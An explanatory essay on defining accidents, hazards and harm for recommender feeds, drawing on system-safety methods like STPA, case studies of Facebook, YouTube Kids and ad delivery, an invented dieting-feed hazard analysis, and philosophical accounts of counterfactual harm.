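# Defining accidents and hazards for recommender systems: what counts as harm when an algorithm affects beliefs and preferences

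## How a recommender works and what safety engineers mean by an accident

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually based on predictions of how that user will react. The items may be posts, videos, products, advertisements or other people's accounts. Recommenders fill social media feeds and order search results, streaming menus and the pages of online shops. A single platform may run many of them, such as one for the main feed, one for notifications and one for suggested accounts to follow.

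Software that picks much of what people read and watch may also affect what they believe and want. Legislators have taken up this concern. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry practitioners, reports more than 75 bills on social media algorithms across 35 US states in 2023 and 2024. Engineers who build aircraft or chemical plants start by listing the events their design must prevent, which is a narrower question than whether the product is harmful. They write this list before they design anything, but there is no agreed list for recommenders.

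### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

A large platform usually recommends items in four stages. The company first removes items that break its rules. The second stage, candidate generation, uses little computation to quickly select items from a pool that can run to billions. The software then scores each candidate for the particular user and moment, and sorts by score. A last pass adjusts the order for other reasons, such as keeping one source from filling the screen, since repetition may hold people's attention today but drive them away over several months.

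The scoring stage needs a closer look. Statistical models, which engineers have trained on past behaviour, estimate the probability that the user will click on the item, like it, comment on it, share it or watch it to the end. Such recorded behaviour goes by the name of engagement. The company attaches a weight to each kind of reaction, and the software adds everything up:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

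A hypothetical feed scores posts only on likes and comments, with a weight of 1 for a like and 15 for a comment. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 15 = 0.25. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 15 = 0.49. B ranks first even though A is more likely to get a like. With the same users and a comment weight of 3, the two posts would tie at 0.13, and with any lower weight A would rank first.

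Comments are also an ambiguous signal because, as Moehring and colleagues point out, people comment both on what they enjoy and on what they strongly dislike. Post B scores 0.49 in either case. To tell the two apart, an operator can add a term that lowers a post's score. Suppose the invented feed also predicts clicks on a "not interested" button and gives them a weight of −30, and the predicted chance of a click is 1% for B and 0.1% for A. B's score drops to 0.19 and A's to 0.22, so A ranks first again.

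Real formulas have contained terms like this. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* examined the ranking code that Twitter released in 2023 and found a high weight on predicted negative feedback. Twitter had already changed the published weights once by the time the analysis appeared, and platforms tend to adjust such numbers often. Twitter's successor, X, released new ranking code on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. xAI's accompanying documentation, *X algorithm*, describes a feed that mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from the rest of the platform. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current chatbots, estimates the probability of each reaction, and the final score is again a weighted combination. It is uncertain how much of the live system this covers, because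 X released only part of the code and left the role of its Grok model in the ranking unclear, according to *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI.

Other companies disclose less, but their disclosures fit the same pattern. Meta's systems predict how likely people are to tap, watch or otherwise respond. TikTok aims to increase how many users come back and how long they stay. For some recommenders, engineers replace the explicit sum with rules that assign a value to each past action, then train a neural network to predict that value directly. The labelling rules, rather than a visible list of weights, then determine what counts.

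The formula can include more than engagement. A company can add a prediction of how a user would answer a survey question, such as whether a post was worth their time. It can also add scores for the item's toxicity or likelihood of being spam, and give each prediction or score its own weight.

The software records what the user does with the feed, and engineers use the records to train the next version of the models. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers at Facebook, describes this as a feedback loop in which watching a video or liking a post gives the system hints about a person's preferences, and the recommendations become more and more customized. In the invented feed, post B sits at the top, so it has more opportunity than A to collect comments, and those comments enter the next round of training. Creators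 also respond to the system by asking followers for likes or messages, because they believe the ranking rewards these. A feed can therefore behave quite differently after six months even if nobody has rewritten its code.

### Accident, hazard and safety constraint

Industries define basic safety terms differently. One widely applicable set of definitions comes from System Safety, a discipline that American aerospace engineers began in the 1950s. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) sets out its vocabulary and defines an accident as an "undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss". Losses include death, injury, property damage, pollution and mission failure.

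Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, quote Leveson's definition with "undesired and unplanned" instead of "undesired or unplanned". Either wording works for aviation, because plane crashes are both undesired and unplanned. The difference matters more for a feed, because a company may plan for people to spend longer on its app, and some of those people may regret the lost sleep. A loss that followed from the extra hours could still count as an accident under the "or" wording, but the "and" wording would exclude it because the company planned for those hours.

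In Leveson's usage, a hazard is a state of the system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to an accident under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas's (2018) handbook for practising engineers lists two losses for motor vehicles: death or serious injury, and damage to the vehicle or to objects outside it. One of the hazards they derive from these is a vehicle not keeping a safe distance from nearby objects. A car two metres behind a lorry on a motorway is in a hazardous state whether or not the two collide. If the lorry brakes sharply, there is a collision and a loss. If it turns off at the next exit, nobody is hurt, and engineers would call the episode an incident.

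Engineers distinguish hazards from accidents to focus on what designers can control. A car designer can't stop the lorry ahead from braking but can influence the gap between the two vehicles. Leveson therefore draws a system's boundary to include the conditions over which the designer has some control. The designers of a chemical plant can't control the wind or stop a town from growing towards the site, so they treat the uncontrolled release of chemicals as the hazard and the weather as part of the environment.

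Two things that people commonly call hazards fall outside this definition. The first is any state the system must be in to do its job. A car on a road or an aircraft in the air can end up in an accident, but a designer can't eliminate those states and still have a useful product. Diemert and Weber remark that a parcel robot is safest when it stays in its garage. The second is a fault in one part of the system. Leveson and Thomas class brake failure and a distracted operator as possible causes of a hazard, while the hazard is the lack of sufficient distance, whatever caused it.

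A safety constraint restates the hazard as a requirement, in this case that the vehicle must keep a safe distance from nearby objects. Engineers may add a second constraint in case the first fails, for example that the car must detect the short gap and act to prevent a collision. Neither constraint specifies radar or automatic brakes, because Leveson and Thomas want designers to decide what must hold before they decide how to achieve it. The constraint also needs a measure. Air traffic control, for example, has minimum separation standards, which let a controller tell that two aircraft are too close well before they touch.

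A safety constraint is a limit that the system must respect whatever its objective. A driver who is late for a wedding must still keep the same safe distance. A weight in a ranking formula is different because other terms can offset it. The −30 in the invented feed lowers a post's score, but a high enough predicted chance of comments will restore the post's place.

### Why safety belongs to the whole system

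Leveson distinguishes safety from reliability, which is the probability that a part does what its specification requires. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but to judge whether it is safe they also need to know which plant it is in and what the other valves are doing. Leveson also gives the example of a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall but is safe only in the desert.

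Accidents can happen when every part works. Leveson and Thomas describe a case on the ferries of Washington state, where a local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the rental cars on board. The devices worked as intended, so inspecting each car would have found nothing wrong. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

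The same component can also need different constraints in different places. Any automatic door must not close on a person. In a building, it must also open on request in case of fire. On a train, it must stay shut between stations unless passengers have to escape a burning carriage. Those last two demands conflict, and someone has to reconcile them by considering the whole train, not just the door.

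The same distinction applies to recommenders. A model that accurately estimates the chance of a comment is a reliable component, but the safety of the feed also depends on the weights, the people who write the posts, the person who reads them, and the feedback loop that connects them all.

### People choose the losses

People have to decide what counts as a loss. Leveson holds that any safety effort should start with agreeing on which types of accident to consider. In her view, no set of hazards is right or wrong, and the people with a stake in the system agree on which ones to avoid. Leveson and Thomas recommend identifying those people, asking what each of them values, and defining a loss for each value. For example, if the residents near a power station value their lives and its customers value electricity, the losses include death and blackouts.

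One team planning a probe to an icy moon of an outer planet included harm to any organisms there in its list of accidents. The list also included the possibility that a later mission would find microbes from Earth on the moon and mistake them for native life. These counted as losses because scientists cared about them, which no inspection of the spacecraft could have revealed. Lists can also rank accidents. For a robot meant to service the Space Shuttle's heat-shield tiles, loss of the orbiter and crew ranked at the top level, and damage to the robot ranked at the bottom with minor injuries.

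But once people have agreed that a collision is a loss, whether short gaps between cars lead to collisions is a question of fact, not choice, and anyone can investigate it.

According to Leveson, the customer usually defines what counts as an accident, though sometimes a government agency does. Insurers, user groups and professional societies may contribute. A company that is free to build what it likes will weigh its liability and the cost of accidents. An ad-supported platform sells to advertisers and serves users, so it isn't obvious which of them would be the customer.

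### What would a collision be for a feed?

A collision happens at a specific time and place. Witnesses agree that it happened, nearly everyone agrees that it is bad, and engineers know the state that precedes it and can measure that state in metres. To define accidents and hazards for a feed, we need to identify a loss that people are willing to count and an earlier condition of the system, within the designers' control, that leads to the loss when circumstances are bad enough. Even preliminary work on recommenders is limited. Liu and Dean observed in *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* that few works had systematically examined the safety of these systems.

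The proposed losses fall at three levels, which Moehring and colleagues list as harm to "individuals, communities, and society". An individual may lose sleep to compulsive use or see material that encourages self-harm. A community may suffer when incitement spreads against a minority, including members who have never opened the app. Society may lose something people hold in common, such as trust in institutions or the ability of political opponents to live with each other. At any of these levels, the feed may act by changing beliefs (what a person takes to be true) or preferences (what a person wants). For example, a user might come to believe that a safe medicine is dangerous, or might switch from looking for cookery videos to looking for street fights. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, mathematically model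 changes in preferences alongside the recommendations and the harmful content. Writers disagree about when a change in beliefs or preferences amounts to harm, since people also change their minds and tastes for good reasons, sometimes because of something they saw in a feed.

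## Applying hazard analysis to a recommended feed

Liu and Dean applied the engineers' vocabulary to a feed in a short 2022 workshop paper. They started from the feedback loop of control engineering, in which a controller acts on a process and uses information about the result to choose its next action. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room this way. In their version, the controller is the recommendation algorithm, its actions are the recommendations, the controlled process is the user, and the feedback is whatever the user does in response, such as clicking or flagging.

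Calling a person a controlled process sounds sinister, and Liu and Dean concede that the language fits imperfectly, given human agency and free will. They use it to connect with the safety engineering literature, and they say they are not endorsing "mind control" as possible or desirable. The user can also be modeled as the controller who steers the algorithm, which is better for questions of recourse, such as whether someone can get rid of a kind of video they no longer want. Liu and Dean keep the algorithm as the controller because they want to know how to design it.

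### What a controller needs

Any controller has to meet four conditions, which Liu and Dean take from Leveson and from W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of cybernetics. It needs:

- a goal, which includes safety constraints as well as an objective;
- actions that can affect the process;
- a model of the process, which represents its current state and predicts what each action would do;
- observability, meaning enough feedback to work out that state.

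A thermostat has a target temperature, a heater, a built-in assumption that heating warms the room, and a thermometer. Software designers often specify only half of the goal, which corresponds to the thermostat's target temperature. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, they usually specify the reward but no separate constraints.

Liu and Dean compare two controllers to show why feeds are harder to control than cars. Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes a car. Its objective of reaching the destination efficiently and its constraint of obeying traffic law both concern positions and speeds that sensors can record. Physics supplies most of the model, and driving data can refine it. If the sensors miss something, engineers can add another sensor. They can also build the car so that simple approximations of its behavior hold,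 but they can't do this with a feed's readers.

The second controller, Up-Next, recommends what a user should read next. Its objective is just as clear, since the user either clicks or doesn't. But a constraint such as "the recommendation should not make the user more depressed" refers to something no sensor records. It also isn't clear whether the model should include only what the user wants to read now, or their mood and long-term goals as well. Until designers settle this, they can't tell a good estimate of the user's state from a bad one. They also don't know how that state changes over time, and people probably differ a lot. Questionnaires can measure mood, but Liu and Dean judge that they lack the precision engineering analysis needs, and there is no standard way to infer mood from clicks.

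Up-Next can still win more clicks with a model that predicts them reasonably well, even if the model does not register that the user has taken up a new hobby. But that model gives almost no information about whether the user is becoming depressed. A company would therefore notice quickly if Up-Next failed at its objective, because clicks would fall, but Up-Next could breach the constraint for months without any dashboard metric changing.

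### Three failures and their diagnoses

Liu and Dean then use the four conditions to sort three real failures they found through news coverage. They call this analysis preliminary.

In 2018, Facebook changed its news feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", giving higher priority to posts with long comments. The company presented the change as a way to make conversations healthier. A Wall Street Journal investigation later uncovered internal reports that the change had increased toxicity and divisiveness. Liu and Dean argue that Facebook's process model was faulty, because the company failed to anticipate that promoting these posts would promote anger. They think it plausible that long comments had little connection to negative content while engineers were developing the metric, and that the connection grew only once people responded to the new ranking. Publishers responded too, and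 the chief executive of BuzzFeed complained in an email of "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

The problem at YouTube Kids was observability. In 2017, the writer James Bridle described violent and sexual videos on the service, which then relied on users to flag bad content. Young children may not realise that a video is disturbing, or may not know how to react if they do. They may also keep watching, so the company could not detect the problem from flags or watch time until an adult stepped in. YouTube eventually switched to creators it had approved in advance.

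In the last case, Ali and colleagues showed in 2019 that Facebook delivered job and housing ads unevenly by race and gender, partly because of how advertisers bid against each other and partly because of Facebook's predictions of relevance. US federal law forbids discrimination by race and sex in housing and employment. Liu and Dean blame the system's goal, because software that aims ads at the people most likely to click will not show them equally to every group unless someone adds that requirement.

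Legislators had already named the loss in only one of the three cases, advertising. The diagnosis of Facebook's feed assumes that anger and divisiveness are bad but doesn't specify who lost what. It also fits poorly into Liu and Dean's loop, which contains one algorithm and one user, because much of the trouble came from commenters and publishers. The diagnoses are still useful because they point to different repairs. Predicting children's watch time more accurately would not have fixed YouTube Kids, because watch time was a poor signal of what was wrong.

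### The steps of a hazard analysis

Anticipating failures is harder than sorting them after the fact, and Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to do it. The handbook by Leveson and Thomas explains how to carry it out. Analysts start from losses and work backwards to the conditions that could produce them, then to the reasons those conditions might arise, whereas older methods mostly start from parts that could break.

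An invented example shows the steps. A 14-year-old girl watches a few weight-loss videos on a short-video app, and two weeks later most of the videos in her feed promote extreme dieting.

The analysts first agree on the losses with the people who have a stake in the app, such as teenagers, parents, creators and the company. Two would be enough to begin with:

- L-1: a user suffers injury, illness or death.
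- L-2: a user loses access to health information or support.

Next come the hazards. Leveson and Thomas write each one as a system, an unsafe condition and a link to the losses:

- H-1: the feed exceeds a set share of extreme-dieting videos for a minor [L-1].
- H-2: the feed withholds material on treatment and recovery from a minor who is looking for it [L-1, L-2].

"The classifier misses a dieting video" wouldn't qualify as a hazard because it is a cause of one. "The girl already skips meals" wouldn't qualify either, because it is outside the designers' control, and "the feed is unsafe" would be circular. The safety constraint for H-1 requires dieting videos to stay below the set share of a minor's feed. A second constraint could require the system to detect and reduce any excess.

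The handbook's main example is an aircraft's brakes, which must act within "TBD seconds" of touchdown. Engineers can calculate the missing number from the runway's length and the aircraft's speed. The set share in H-1 is also unspecified, but it is much less clear how anyone would choose a value for it.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs whom, with commands running down and feedback running up. In the example, a regulator is at the top, followed by the company's managers, the team that sets the weights and limits, and the ranking software. Watch time, complaints and "not interested" clicks travel back up. Drawing the diagram can expose gaps in the feedback. The girl's parents may notice that she has stopped eating lunch, but they have no way to tell the ranking team, which could change the feed.

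It isn't obvious where the girl belongs in the control diagram. Leveson and Thomas stress that control does not imply obedience, since a pilot can disobey air traffic control in an emergency, and this makes Liu and Dean's picture less sinister. But Leveson and Thomas also tie control to authority and supervision, and say that influencing something does not amount to controlling it. Recommendation software influences the girl but has no authority over her. It may be cleaner to make the feed the controlled process and treat her as part of its surroundings, as the designers of a chemical plant treat the nearby town. The diagram then covers only what the company decides, which is the mix of videos. However, it no longer shows how the videos change what she wants to watch next, which is why Liu and Dean put the user inside the loop.

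Third, the analysts ask how each command in the diagram could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas identify four ways this can happen. The table applies them to one command, in which the ranking software limits the number of dieting videos.

| How the command goes wrong | In the example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The software sets no limit while dieting videos fill most of a 14-year-old's feed | H-1 |
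| Given when it causes a hazard | The software limits recovery videos along with dieting videos while she is searching for help | H-2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The software applies the limit three weeks after the share became excessive | H-1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software lifts the limit after two days, while her viewing history still pushes dieting videos to the top | H-1 |

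Each entry includes the circumstances because they determine whether limiting dieting videos is safe. The analysts can also turn these entries into requirements, for example that the software must apply the limit within a certain number of days.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a command might go wrong. The limit might be missing because the girl gave a false birth date and her account lists her as 19. The software might label the videos as fitness content. It might treat her long watch time as a sign of enjoyment, although she could be fascinated, distressed or working on a school project. Scenarios also cover commands that are given but not properly carried out. The main feed might respect the limit while a separate recommender for notifications keeps sending her dieting videos. Another scenario involves no malfunction. The labels are accurate and the predictions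 are good, but nobody wrote a limit.

STPA considers the worst case, however unlikely. H-1 is still a hazard even if most teenagers would get bored of dieting videos and scroll on, because some would not. This approach suits a product whose average user may be fine while a few are badly hurt. The worst case is, however, harder to bound for a feed than for a car. A safe following distance exists because physics limits how abruptly a lorry can stop, but no such limit applies to human vulnerability, and a single recipe could conceivably upset someone who is recovering from an eating disorder. Leveson and Thomas don't count a state as a hazard if the system must be in it to do its job. That would presumably exclude the recipe, but the analysts would still have to decide what the feed's job is.

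### Adapting the method to AI

Several writers have applied system safety to AI in general. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to developers who treat a system as safe once it does what they intended. In her view, safety is about harm to others, and what developers intend can itself cause harm. A feed that raises watch time as its designers hoped could still breach H-1. Khlaaf also wants developers to state the operating conditions for which they designed a system, as makers of automated cars do. For a feed, developers might state whether they designed it for 14-year-olds.

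Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws seven lessons from Leveson's work. He recommends that investigators ask which constraints were missing and who should have enforced them, instead of tracing a chain of events back to a root cause. He is also wary of building safety into the software's objective, because this combines many dangerous situations into a single number without describing any of them. A negative weight in a ranking formula has the same weakness.

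Dobbe's example of harm without a crash is from the Netherlands, where authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, based partly on algorithmic risk scores. Many fell deeply into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe applies the same four conditions as Liu and Dean. The scores informed decisions about families but used illegitimate inputs, the model omitted the effects of a false accusation on a household, and the goal contained no safeguards. He argues that modelling those effects would have made it clear that families needed a way to contest an accusation.

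Another of Dobbe's lessons, that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, may matter more for feeds. The drift is especially likely under pressure to cut costs, and engineers can predict and watch for it. A ranking team that adjusts weights every week might see nothing alarming in any one change, yet a year later the feed could be one that nobody would have approved at the start. Dobbe recommends audits, accident investigations and systems for reporting problems.

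*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) presents a step-by-step guideline called PHASE, or Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems. To develop it, the researchers ran STPA on software that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin pump and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The steps needed few changes, although none of the three cases was a recommender. The storyboard case is the closest to a feed in one respect, because its losses included declines in creativity and diversity, which can happen without anyone being injured.

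Rismani and colleagues sort losses into safety-critical, performance-related and sociotechnical ones, with privacy and autonomy in the last group. They also add unsafe actions between people, such as giving a team the wrong safety requirements or no time to meet them before a launch. They claim that the guideline lets analysts study the whole system, include social causes, trace each harm to someone who could prevent it, and keep watching for new hazards as the system changes. Their evidence comes from reflecting on three analyses they did and from a small pilot with students, which shows that people can carry out the analysis but not that it prevents harm.

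Hazard analysis has acknowledged limits when applied to a recommended feed. A diagram of commands and feedback captures social influence poorly, which is a serious gap because friends and creators influence what people watch. The analysts' own values also affect the result, and a thorough analysis takes time and expertise.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) try to solve the problem of cost in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. They used a large language model to help apply STPA to a low-stakes recommender, a chatbot that suggests hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. The model produced the hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. One hazard they say they would not have thought of themselves was that the software might send people to ecologically sensitive areas.

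Even the merged list is long by the standard of Leveson and Thomas, who advise analysts to group their hazards if they have more than about seven to ten. For other products, the hazard can also be the opposite of what the list names. Hong and colleagues list a failure to personalize recommendations as a hazard, and one suggested remedy is to let users connect their social media or fitness accounts. In the dieting example, the feed filled with dieting content because it was closely personalized. A model can produce candidate hazards quickly, but people must still decide which of them matter, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge.

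Practitioners have been slow to adopt hazard analysis. Hong and colleagues cite interview studies, including *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023) by Rismani and colleagues, in which practitioners hesitated to add it to fast-moving software work. They said they lacked incentives, managerial support and resources.

### Harm that has no date

Many of the harms that people attribute to feeds build up over months, so unlike a collision, they can't be dated to a particular day. The girl in the example may eat slightly less each week, and political opponents may come to dislike each other more by a fraction of a degree a month. Hong and colleagues define a loss as an undesirable event and give polarization as an example, without noting that polarization is gradual.

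The wording is easy to fix. Leveson and Thomas say only that a loss involves something of value to stakeholders, and their examples include pollution and damage to reputation, both of which can accumulate. Safety rules in other settings already cover slow injuries. Noisy machinery can damage hearing over years, so employers limit workers' daily exposure to noise. H-1 similarly limits the share of dieting videos.

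The practical difficulty is greater. Setting noise limits requires knowing roughly how much damage a given amount of noise does, and a comparable figure for dieting videos would have to come from research on feeds. Engineers also learn by investigating accidents, but a harm that develops gradually has no event to trigger an investigation. Two of Dobbe's three sources of feedback, investigations and reports, depend on somebody noticing that something has gone wrong. Analysts could create an event by choosing a threshold, such as a diagnosis of an eating disorder. But the date of a diagnosis depends on when a girl's parents took her to a doctor. By then she may also have changed schools, lost a friend and gone through puberty, and the longer a harm takes to develop, the more of these other possible causes there are.

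The loss is also inside a person, where the company can't measure it. Drawing the boundary around the feed makes the hazard measurable, because a company can count videos without knowing anyone's state of mind. But to tell whether the hazard leads to the loss, the company still has to know how the videos affect people, and Liu and Dean's doubts about psychological models apply there.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue against treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They would define the field by its aim of preventing or reducing harm from AI, which includes misinformation and damage to democracy. On that view, harms that fit badly into a hazard analysis deserve just as much attention. That seems right, though a ranking team would still need some way to write requirements that address them.

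### Whose losses go on the list?

STPA starts from a list of losses that must come from outside the method. Liu and Dean accept this and call for discussion among ethicists, designers, users and lawmakers. Rismani and colleagues suggest drawing on published lists of AI harms, industry regulations and research with affected communities.

A defender of STPA can reply that this is how the method should work. Leveson and Thomas allow any loss that is unacceptable to any stakeholder, so psychological harm, loneliness and polarization can go on the list as soon as a stakeholder objects to them. The reply is correct as far as it goes, and it answers the complaint that hazard analysis can't handle intangible harm.

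Hazard analysis doesn't resolve disagreements between stakeholders about what counts as a loss. The creator of a dieting video may count a limit on its reach as a loss of income, and an advertiser may count fewer hours of viewing as a loss. Leveson and Thomas say that stakeholders can rank losses, but they don't say whose ranking prevails. Dobbe warns that methods like this one always impose or reinforce power relationships, and he wants analysts to make this explicit so that the people who need protection benefit. If the company draws up the list of losses alone, it may well put its own first.

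Because the list of losses is open, it also doesn't separate harm from dissatisfaction, a distinction that matters for feeds. The handbook's sample losses include both loss of life and loss of customer satisfaction. An analyst could therefore list "the user is bored by the recommendations" next to "the user becomes ill", and STPA would treat both the same way.

STPA starts from what stakeholders say they value, but a feed, unlike a bridge or an aircraft, may change what they value. In January, the girl might have said that she wanted to stay healthy and would have counted an eating disorder as a loss. By December, after a year of dieting videos, she might say that she wants above all to be thin and would count a limit on the videos as a loss. STPA has no step for deciding which answer to use when the feed may have helped to produce the second one.

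## Harm, dissatisfaction and changed preferences

The girl in the dieting example gave different answers in January and December about what she values. An analyst would record a different answer depending on when they asked, so a definition of harm has to rest on something besides her approval. Philosophers have looked for such a definition for decades, mostly by considering medical treatments, robberies and assaults.

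The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg defined harm as a setback to a person's legitimate interests. According to *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, he distinguished two kinds of interest. Welfare interests, such as physical health and freedom from coercion, are those a person must secure before she can pursue her goals. Ulterior interests are the goals and projects she pursues. Extreme dieting sets back a girl's welfare interest in her health, whatever her goals are. A feed that keeps a novelist from finishing her book sets back an ulterior interest, and recognizing this harm requires knowing about the book.

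### Worse off than what?

Any setback involves a comparison. On the most widely accepted view, the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into mathematics. They give each outcome a number for how good it is for the person and choose a default action to compare with. Then

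harm = max(0, well-being under the default − actual well-being)

and the benefit is the same with the subtraction reversed. Nobody can observe one person under both actions, so the expected harm is an average over what would probably have happened.

In the main example, half the patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. Drug A cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Drug B cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so survival is the same, but half the people it kills would have recovered on their own. Drug B therefore saves 40% of patients and harms 10%. Drug A saves 30% and harms nobody, and doctors prefer it.

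Richens and colleagues prove that the expected benefit minus the expected harm always equals the average effect, which is 30 percentage points for both drugs. Likewise, a feed that lifts the mood of 40% of its users and lowers that of 10% by the same amount has the same average effect as one that lifts the mood of 30% and lowers nobody's, so the two feeds would score equally in an experiment that compares average mood. Measuring the harm and benefit separately requires a causal model of how each person would have fared otherwise, although Richens and colleagues can put an upper limit on the harm without one.

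They also propose multiplying the harm by a chosen factor and subtracting the result from whatever the software maximises. In a dosing model for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, this could cut the expected harm by 90% with a loss of only 2% of the treatment effect. The method still weighs harm against benefit rather than setting a safety constraint, so a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm.

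The formula needs a default action, and the choice of default can change whether an action counts as a harm or a benefit. Suppose a teenager's well-being is 5 out of 10 with a feed ranked by engagement. It would be 6 with a chronological feed and 4 without the app, because her classmates arrange everything on it. The ranked feed harms her by one point if the default is the chronological feed, but benefits her by one point if the default is no app. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever is asking. They think "was this harmful?" has no answer until someone names a default, just as a treatment can only be called effective compared with some alternative. *Some acts really harm* argues that some acts can be called harmful without qualification.

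In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman tests four candidate baselines. The simplest is how the person was doing before. It fails for a patient who keeps declining despite a treatment that slows the disease, because he is worse off than before even though the treatment helped him. It would also fail for feeds, because many teenagers' moods dip during adolescence whatever app they use.

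Another baseline is what would otherwise have happened. In Immerman's counterexample, a man with a violent temper chokes someone he would have dismembered if he hadn't taken anger management classes. The victim is better off than he would otherwise have been, but the choking surely harmed him. Philosophers call this the preemption problem. A company could exploit it by arguing that if its app had not shown the girl dieting videos, a rival app would have shown her worse ones.

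A baseline of minimum moral duty avoids that result, because nobody's duty includes choking people. But a parent who throws a rock at a dog to protect a toddler does what duty requires and still harms the dog. Immerman prefers to compare how the person fared with how she would have fared if the other party had done nothing to her, which handles all three cases. But it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean for a feed. It could mean having no feed, or showing posts in chronological order, which is also a design that somebody chose. Immerman also treats neglect as a failure to help, which can be very wrong without being a harm. Hazard H-2 in the dieting example, where the feed withholds recovery videos from a girl who is looking for them, might then involve no harm.

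Problems like these led Ben Bradley to argue in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that moral theorists should stop using the concept of harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern quote his verdict in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that attempts to explain the concept are "a mess". According to de Villiers-Botha in *Harm* (2017), Bradley considers the counterfactual account the most plausible one but thinks that preemption and omission are fatal to it. In *Harm* (2016), Hanna defends the account against two common objections.

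Richens and colleagues also think the definition can be defended. They note that its problem cases are already familiar from the study of causation. If Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have robbed him, one can hold Eve's behaviour fixed and ask what Alice's robbery did by itself. The same step resolves the case of the company with the worse rival. Beckers and colleagues instead say that an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below a default level of well-being when another action would have led to a better one. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) states the causal part as a contrast, in which doing one thing rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful and is impractical for large models.

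Bradley's conclusion matters less to a ranking team than to a moral philosopher. The team needs a list of bad outcomes and a stated baseline for deciding whether the feed contributed to them, not a definition that covers every conceivable case. The list can be non-comparative, like the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's, which contains pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. *What it means for an event to harm* also makes a useful distinction between harm in some respect and harm overall. An app may make a boy lose sleep but bring him friends, and leave him better off on balance. A hazard analysis would still list the lost sleep, just as a carmaker can't offset injuries against shorter journeys.

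### Four cases

Satisfaction and harm can occur in any combination.

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfied** | A keen cook gets a recipe she enjoys | A person with an eating disorder welcomes dieting videos |
| **Dissatisfied** | A viewer gets a dull film suggestion | An infertile woman keeps getting fertility adverts after trying to opt out |

The fertility adverts example comes from a real complaint about YouTube, which *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) cites along with eating-disorder content on TikTok. The woman's dislike of the adverts is evidence that something is wrong, and a company that tracked complaints or opt-outs could notice it. In the eating-disorder case, every signal the company normally collects is favourable. The viewer watches to the end, presses "like" and might say in a survey that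 the videos were worth her time.

If the viewer of the dull film would have enjoyed another film more, he is slightly worse off than he might have been, which is a small harm on the counterfactual account. Applied strictly, that account would make every imperfect recommendation an accident. Feinberg's definition works better here because a tedious evening barely affects anyone's interests, so it counts as dissatisfaction rather than harm. But applying his definition requires judging which interests count and how large a setback has to be. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) shows how small losses can add up. Someone who stays on a platform against his own wishes may lose only the chance to do his laundry, but over time he can lose years to scrolling, which plausibly sets back his interests.

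Kovacs and colleagues tried to record harm and dissatisfaction separately by combining film ratings with content warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a website where users vote on whether a film contains things like gore or the death of a parent. The combined data cover 32,604 films and 137 warnings. On a scale from 0.5 to 5, films with a warning for blood or gore scored 0.15 points lower on average, while films with a warning for alcohol abuse scored 0.06 points higher. A warning therefore doesn't reliably indicate a low rating. It isn't direct evidence of harm either, because many people like gory films. Some viewers can use warnings to avoid content they don't want to see, and Kovacs and colleagues want viewers to make that choice themselves.

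They also propose measuring amplification as the share of a person's recommendations that carry a warning, divided by the share in her history, minus one. If 10% of the films she has watched carry a warning and 15% of her recommendations do, amplification is 50%. The measure depends heavily on her history. A girl who has watched only dieting videos, all of which carry a warning, and is recommended only more of them has an amplification of zero.

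### Watching more than one wants to

Ratings and clicks can also mislead when nobody is ill. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, so the host concludes that he loves them and refills the bowl. But the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, he might have welcomed a refill.

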